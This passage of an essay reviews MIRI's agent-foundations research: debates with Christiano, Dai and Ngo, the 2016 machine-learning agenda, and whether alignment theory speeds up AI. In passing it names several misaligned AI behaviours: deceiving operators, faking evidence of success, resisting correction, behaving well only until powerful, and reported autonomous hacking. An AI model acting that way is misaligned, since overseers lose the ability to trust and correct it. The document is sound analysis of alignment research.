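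They also disagreed about how the two research programmes were related. Christiano hoped to make an AI more capable by dividing hard problems into small steps that an AI imitating a person could do. He said MIRI needed to divide thinking into even smaller steps that a computer could carry out, such as a single logical deduction, so anyone who solved MIRI's problem would also have solved his. Dai wasn't convinced, because MIRI's solution might require an agent to search for the action that scores highest by its own values, which a person who can't state their values couldn't do.

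Speed is the difference that matters most for a pivotal act. Dai asked how an AI whose overseers forbid effective but dangerous methods could compete with one whose owners don't care about the danger. He pointed out that MIRI's AI could be slower than its rivals in most fields as long as it was far enough ahead in a few important ones. Christiano answered that he would prefer a competitive system but that his approach didn't require one, and that people should compare the two approaches on the same goal. This seems right, because a team that needs only one pivotal act could accept a slow AI that learned its reasoning from people, provided the team had enough of a lead.

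### Realism about rationality

The argument about applicability rests on a disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* traces the usual name for it to Richard Ngo, who in September 2018 described a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, that works for any everyday object, whereas nobody can write down a formula for an organism's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of the mindset at the time and thought it made people too ready to believe in an ideal decision theory or a simple framework for all intelligence.

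If intelligence is like momentum, a theory developed by thinking about ideal agents might also apply to a neural network, which would answer much of Dewey's objection. If it is like fitness, the theory may not describe any system that people build. A critic, apparently Rohin Shah, argued that engineers can build on physics in a way they can't build on the mathematics of fitness. Satellite navigation wouldn't work without relativity, but he struggled to name anything in everyday life that depends on a theory of fitness. Another participant replied that theory is often essential in messy subjects too, though applying it takes a lot of data.

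Several of MIRI's defenders rejected the choice. One, apparently Abram Demski, said that MIRI's view was closer to the fitness side and that the value of its research didn't depend much on the answer. That is consistent with research that aims only to reduce confusion, since people can become less confused about fitness without finding a formula for it. It is harder to reconcile with building an AI from first principles, which needs a theory exact enough to base a design on.

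Ngo has since changed his mind and now largely endorses the position he named. He argues that the subjects Newton and Darwin explained had also looked too complicated for a simple theory. He accepts that some subjects really are messy, but argues that people can't easily tell these from subjects they don't yet understand. The success of neural networks doesn't settle the question, since engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat.

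### How the forecasts fared

Ten years after the review, its reservation about deep learning looks well founded. The leading AI systems are neural networks, and MIRI's theory has not led the field to build a different kind of system. In *What just happened* (2026), Ngo writes that Christiano was right to expect "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo says that people have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

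MIRI has also moved away from agent foundations. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. This partly supports Open Philanthropy's doubts about progress. But MIRI's departure doesn't mean it decided that task AGIs never needed a theory, since it could believe that one is necessary and still expect it to come too late.

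Training on human approval has meanwhile become standard practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Dewey, who had said he would be very surprised if learning from humans didn't apply to early advanced AI, was clearly right about this.

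It is much less clear that the method produces the caution Dewey hoped for. Ngo has cited incidents of AI systems hacking autonomously as a reason to doubt that technical AI safety is going well. But approving an AI's answers is less than Dewey asked for, since he wanted people to approve the reasoning behind them.

Dewey had also predicted that if a lack of theory left developers open to many unforeseen problems, some would probably appear early, in systems too weak to do enormous damage, and researchers could then notice that they needed something like HRAD. He made an exception for an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. Failures have appeared early, but it is much less clear that they reveal a need for HRAD, since an AI that breaks into computers may be reasoning well toward the wrong goal.

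Ngo criticises Christiano's research programme more harshly than his predictions. He agrees with Yudkowsky that dividing a problem among many safe reasoners only moves the difficulty into how they interact, and he says the engineering soon lost its connection with the theory. Christiano had argued that imitating people was safe, yet he and his colleagues added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo thinks someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. Christiano had already argued that human feedback wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success, and that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo doubts this, partly because of OpenAI's result with the smaller model.

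Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. In his view, neither gave enough weight to the possibility that developers would build an AGI without understanding it, and that someone would then use a theory of intelligence to align it. This is why he now favours agent foundations, as a way of aligning neural networks.

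Ngo's proposal gives the theory a use that doesn't depend on replacing deep learning, but it still faces Dewey's original doubt about whether the theory can describe a neural network at all. Ngo also uses the term "agent foundations" broadly. In the discussion of his essays, he included some game theory and causal models of agents, so his support for the field doesn't imply support for each problem on the 2014 list. He acknowledged that he still had to explain why this research would help alignment more than it helps people build powerful AI.

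An early contributor to the field wrote in a comment that he saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AIs that companies are building now. The commenter is evidently Vladimir Slepnev, whose result on cooperation between programs became the centre of a later paper. He called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

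## Agent foundations as contingency research

Someone can think agent foundations deserved funding without believing that a task AGI needs it. MIRI could have worked on its theory without expecting to need it, because it would help in some futures and nobody knew which one was coming.

In a September fundraising appeal, MIRI (2016) said that its long-term plans depended on how AI developed, which was highly uncertain, so it mostly chose work that it expected to be useful in a wide variety of scenarios. In the more hopeful scenarios, people would first solve "a weak version of the alignment problem for limited AI systems", then use those systems to prevent accidents and misuse while they took their time over the full problem.

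The argument for working on the theory early is that theory takes a long time and extra money or people can't speed it up much, that hardly anyone else would do it, and that it would help with many kinds of AI.

Even if all three are true, the theory helps only if it is ready before AGI, it applies to the AI that people build, and those people learn of it and use it. Suppose, for illustration, that these further conditions are independent and each has an even chance of being met. The theory then helps in one case out of eight. That could still be worth paying for, since a catastrophe would be so bad and the research was cheap. In 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million.

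### Soares's five problems

In a question-and-answer session that MIRI (2016) held in October, Soares recalled five big open problems that he had named the year before:

1. reasoning about logical uncertainty in a way that becomes good in the long run;
2. identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a measure of how good each outcome is;
3. learning about an environment from inside it;
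4. working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
5. reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

Working out what goals refer to is the problem most obviously relevant to a task AGI. If its operators tell it to protect a forest, it has to keep applying that order to the actual forest, even if it starts describing the world in terms of cells or molecules instead of trees.

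Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the five problems within five years. Garrabrant then thought of logical induction while walking to work, and Soares counted it as serious progress on two, "maybe three". He didn't say which, but they presumably include logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter reasoners, since a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Another answer in the session reported early insights into decision theory. In some cases, agents that used logical inductors to model the world learned sensible beliefs about their own actions.

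By this standard, MIRI was well ahead of schedule. But Soares also said that logical induction was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and wasn't very useful in isolation. He valued it as a step towards understanding good reasoning, and as evidence that MIRI's mathematical intuitions and methods worked. If most of the benefit comes only when several results are combined, the theory is a poor contingency plan, because AGI may arrive before it is finished.

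### The machine-learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI began dividing its research time about equally between the 2014 agenda and a new one led by Jessica Taylor. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to align learning systems much more capable than those of the time.

In one hypothetical case, a team asks an AI for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies. It might reject a plan to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories, which would work quickly but damage the biosphere. A task AGI has to produce the first sort of plan reliably.

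| Research area | Aim | Possible use in a task AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | An AI that notices when its training examples don't settle a case | It asks its operators about unclear cases |
| Robust human imitation | An AI that imitates people well at difficult tasks | It does what a trusted person would do |
| Informed oversight | An AI that acts in ways its overseers can assess accurately | Its operators can check its work |
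| Generalizable environmental goals | An AI with goals about the world, not about its sensor readings | It does the job instead of faking the evidence |
| Conservative concepts | An AI whose concepts leave out very unusual examples | It avoids bizarre readings of an order |
| Impact measures | An AI that achieves its goals with few side effects | It does little damage along the way |
| Mild optimization | An AI that stops once it has done well enough | It doesn't keep making the car pinker |
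| Averting instrumental incentives | An AI without the usual incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources | Its operators can correct it |

Impact measures and mild optimisation most closely fit the definition of a task AGI, which must finish each order with a bounded amount of effort. A sovereign would have less use for them because its job would be to keep improving the world. The other areas could help with either kind of AI, though asking people and accepting their corrections matter most when people are still giving the orders.

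The work on ambiguity shows what kind of guarantee Taylor and colleagues wanted. They repeat a well-known story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network was classifying the pictures by brightness.

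A system using KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning would instead keep every hypothesis that fits its data and answer only when they all agree. In the story, one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that the user cares about brightness. They disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the system asks a person. Under certain conditions, it asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors.

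This is much better suited to a pivotal act than the guarantee for a logical inductor, which may be wrong on any finite number of days. But it requires one of the system's hypotheses to be correct, and in 2016 researchers knew efficient methods only for simple sets of hypotheses. So the newer agenda also had a wide gap between what researchers could prove and what anyone could build.

### What the split of effort implies

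Logical uncertainty, tiling and decision theory are not among the eight areas. In the question-and-answer session, Taylor said much of the new research was about task-directed AGI, which developers can limit, for example by not letting it improve itself. This suggests MIRI saw the new agenda as the more direct way to make a limited system safe.

This doesn't mean MIRI thought such a system could do without the older work. Taylor and colleagues called the 2014 agenda valuable, and MIRI continued to spend half its time on it. The two agendas also overlap, since the 2014 one already covered ambiguity and correction outside its section on highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

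Some of the new problems may also lead back to the old ones. For example, measuring an AI's side effects generally requires comparing what happens after it acts with what would have happened otherwise, which raises the question of counterfactuals. But developers might manage with a rough comparison, as people do when assessing the effects of a new road.

MIRI's staff gave reasons for the split that had little to do with what a limited AI requires. Soares attributed it to new researchers with their own views of the problem and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy. Taylor said her group had asked what research it would do if AGI were about 20 years away and used technology similar to deep learning. She thought this case deserved extra attention because people would have done less safety research before AGI arrived if it came soon. The equal split therefore looks more like a hedge against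 uncertainty about when AGI would arrive and what it would be like.

### Slow, neglected and widely useful

The history of the five problems supports the claim that theoretical work is hard to speed up, but it also shows that progress is hard to predict. Logical induction arrived sooner than Soares expected, while more than a decade after work on tiling began, researchers still describe their results as unrealistic. This is a reason to start early without relying on finishing in time.

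In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's history of the field, one participant argued that faster AI progress leaves researchers less serial time, in which each idea can build on the one before, and that hiring more people later can't fully make up for the loss. Another replied that many sciences have to wait for engineers, as thermodynamics did for the steam engine. Someone else objected that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat.

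Black was an experimenter, so the example suggests that theory and machines advance together. If the same is true of AI, MIRI's theoretical work may have progressed slowly partly because it began before there was anything like an AGI to study. A year of early work would then be worth less than a year of later work.

The claim about neglect has held up better. MIRI said its role was to solve parts of the problem that were a poor fit for industry and academia. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he would see MIRI as much less crucial if others were already doing all the important safety research, and Soares said something similar. Very few people outside MIRI's circle took up HRAD, though others did take up some of the topics on the machine-learning agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, came out the same year and overlapped with that agenda a fair amount.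 Taylor admitted other people might have studied some of her topics anyway, perhaps significantly later.

Neglect makes each extra researcher more important only if the subject is worth studying, and Dewey had counted the lack of interest in HRAD against it. Neglect also makes the results less likely to reach the people who build AI. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, expected the leading teams to eagerly adopt alignment tools that an expert could easily recognize as useful, but logical induction was clearly not such a tool.

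The claim that the theory helps with many kinds of AI is the weakest of the three. Any realistic AI has to cope with logical uncertainty, so MIRI's questions are very general, but its answers need not be. When Taylor and her colleagues planned for an AGI that resembled deep learning, they wrote a different list of problems. That kind of AGI now looks most likely, and Dewey had already given HRAD only a small chance of helping.

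A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety defends agent foundations on different grounds. He expects alignment problems to come in waves, with people facing each wave only if they get through the one before. The current wave is about getting language models to behave acceptably. He thinks people's intuitions will be of little use after the first few waves, so they will need theory.

This may be a good reason to fund agent foundations, but it applies poorly to the pivotal act. The limited AI was supposed to give people time, which they could use to prepare for later waves. They would need the theory before the act only if an AI capable of a pivotal act already belonged to one of those waves.

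Contingency research is also worth less if the danger is smaller. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment makes no further progress, from 40–50 to 5–8 per cent. Transformer disagrees with the optimists and argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Even at Dalrymple's lower figure, a small research programme could be worth funding if it had a reasonable chance of helping.

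### What became of the research

Taylor left MIRI in 2017, the same year MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, gave a short history of the organisation. His history includes a period of agent foundations from 2013 and one for the new programme from 2017 to 2020, but none for the machine-learning agenda.

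MIRI kept most of the 2017 programme confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far it drew on either agenda. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Over the next two years, MIRI supported both this programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

By the time of Bourgon's report, Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment with their present cognitive ability. They wanted to make people smarter first, perhaps by running human minds as software, and then have those smarter people work out alignment. Yudkowsky had once suggested something similar as a pivotal act, with an AI scanning the researchers' brains. In the newer plan, people have to enhance human intelligence without AGI, while governments hold back AI development.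 A commenter objected that the technology for this looked many decades away, while dangerous AI looked only a few years away.

If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, people as they are now probably can't finish the theory in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. That doesn't make the theory unnecessary, and the smarter researchers might have to start with the same problems.

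Bourgon says people at MIRI differed in how hopeful they were about this approach. One colleague added a dissent to the report, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulation, including safety standards. That would give the theory a use even if nobody attempted a pivotal act.

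Agent foundations then lost its main institution. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter said a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network, had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members. The network had received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers still had no institution to replace MIRI. The subject was at least as neglected as in 2016.

### Failing gracefully

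In 2026 Ngo criticised Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little in 2016. Wei Dai objected that a larger grant would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving Friendly AI. He acknowledged that MIRI was by then moving to a task AGI, or had largely done so, but didn't think this affected his point much.

Ngo replied that MIRI's plan was the kind that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, rather than spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. If MIRI got stuck, it wouldn't have built anything dangerous. If it succeeded, it would understand agency much better and be much less confused about what to do next.

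Events support the first half of this claim, since MIRI did get stuck and its theorems have done no obvious harm. Another participant contrasted that outcome with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which some people think made the situation worse.

But a plan like this fails safely only if people wait for the first step to succeed before taking the second. Dai recalled hearing from Taylor, sometime after 2016, that MIRI wanted recruits for a determined attempt to build AGI. If this second-hand account is accurate, MIRI may have been preparing to build AGI before it had solved agent foundations. MIRI's other activities could also have effects that its theorems did not. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that MIRI co-hosted.

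Dai also expressed doubt to Ngo that the next steps would go well even if MIRI solved agent foundations. He thinks people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and cites as an example MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI with a small team and potentially just one philosopher.

Ngo compared a solution to agent foundations with expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions. He conceded that most people don't expect agent foundations to produce anything nearly as powerful, but said its leading researchers would agree with him and had the clearest idea of how to reach such a solution.

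The comparison is a weak answer to Dai. Expected utility theory is a rule for choosing, given one's goals and beliefs, but people who understand it well still make terrible strategic decisions. Another participant in the discussion thought that Thomas Schelling's largely informal work on conflict had proved more fruitful than John von Neumann's mathematical game theory, and that Schelling's policy advice looked better in retrospect.

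Dai's doubt is less serious for a task AGI than for a sovereign, because the operators of a task AGI can leave questions about the long-run future until later. They still have to choose the pivotal act, decide when to trust the machine, and give up their power over it afterwards. A theory of agency might help them decide whether to trust the machine, but it is hard to see how it would help much with the other two.

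Dai has suggested a more modest kind of preparation, in which philosophers make the hard problems clearer to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, without necessarily working on the problems directly. This could be useful even if nobody found a solution in time, but someone replied that developers probably wouldn't use such work unless its author made a great effort to reach the right people.

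### Whether theory speeds up AI

The idea of failing gracefully also assumes that a partly finished theory does no damage. In the 2016 question-and-answer session, Bourgon warned that designs for alignable AI might also help someone build unaligned AI, in which case MIRI would have to be more careful with them. The secrecy of the 2017 programme would have reduced this risk, but it also kept outsiders from checking the work or building on it.

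Several people pressed the objection in the 2026 discussion. One argued that a scientific insight applies more widely than an engineering advance, so it could do more to speed up AI. They cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's theoretical work on defining intelligence, which arguably helped people understand what AGI would be. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. Another participant suggested that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility had made reward a meaningful concept, and so perhaps hastened reinforcement learning. Someone else asked what discovery in agent foundations could help with alignment but not with capabilities.

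MIRI's results have probably done little to speed up AI so far, because AI developers have found little use for them. Research on practical systems has a much worse record in this respect. *What just happened* describes how alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the last decade, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

This comparison favours agent foundations, but only while the theory remains impractical. If it becomes good enough to help a careful team build a safe AI, it will probably help careless teams too. Soares might answer that some acceleration would be acceptable if it mainly sped up designs that people can align, since his top priority was for the first AGIs to have such designs. A team planning a pivotal act would want its own AI to arrive sooner. It would have to decide whether to publish the theory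 and perhaps help its rivals catch up, or keep it secret and risk missing a mistake that an outsider would have found.
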